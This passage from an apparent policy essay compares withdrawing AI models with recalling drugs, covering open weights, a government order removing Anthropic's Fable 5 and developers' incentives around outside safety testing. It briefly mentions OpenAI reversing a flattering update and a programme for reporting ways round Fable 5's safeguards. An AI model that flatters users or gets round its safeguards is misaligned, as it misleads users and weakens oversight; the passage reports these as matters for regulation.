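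None of this works for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and share copies. The developer can take down the original files or publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. After OpenAI reversed the flattering update, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed that it couldn't have done so with an open-source model.

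The European Commission's power to order a recall could stop companies from selling access in Europe to a model whose weights are public, but it could not remove private copies. Developers can still use a safety study finished after the weights are public to warn users and improve the next model, but they can't undo the release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren advise refusing an activity at the start if it will be hard to stop later. Their advice applies more strongly here than to any drug, so the important tests have to come before the weights are published.

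### Whether officials would hesitate

The June order suggests that officials can be much less reluctant to remove an AI model than the FDA is to remove a drug. They acted three days after release, without a hearing, on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. Several of the FDA's reasons for restraint were absent. The Commerce Department had not approved Fable 5, so it had no earlier decision to reverse, although Anthropic says that the government had helped test the safeguards before launch. Users could switch to other models. Officials also feared a cyberattack by a foreign power, and the public might well blame them for one if they had ignored a warning.

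It is only one case, and the government's dispute with Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act. They also reversed the decision within three weeks. The reaction to GPT-4o's retirement suggests that the same step would be much harder with an older model that many people felt attached to, especially if the harm were slow and no one could say which users it had affected. Officials would then probably be about as cautious as drug regulators. The European Commission may provide better evidence if it opens formal cases, because it has to follow a published procedure.

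The order also punished a bad finding, whereas no government has publicly removed a model because a safety study was missing. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the order raised developers' estimate of r and gave them no reason to raise q. A developer considering only its financial interest might decide to let fewer outsiders probe its models. Anthropic instead started a programme for security researchers to report new ways round Fable 5's safeguards when it restored the model.
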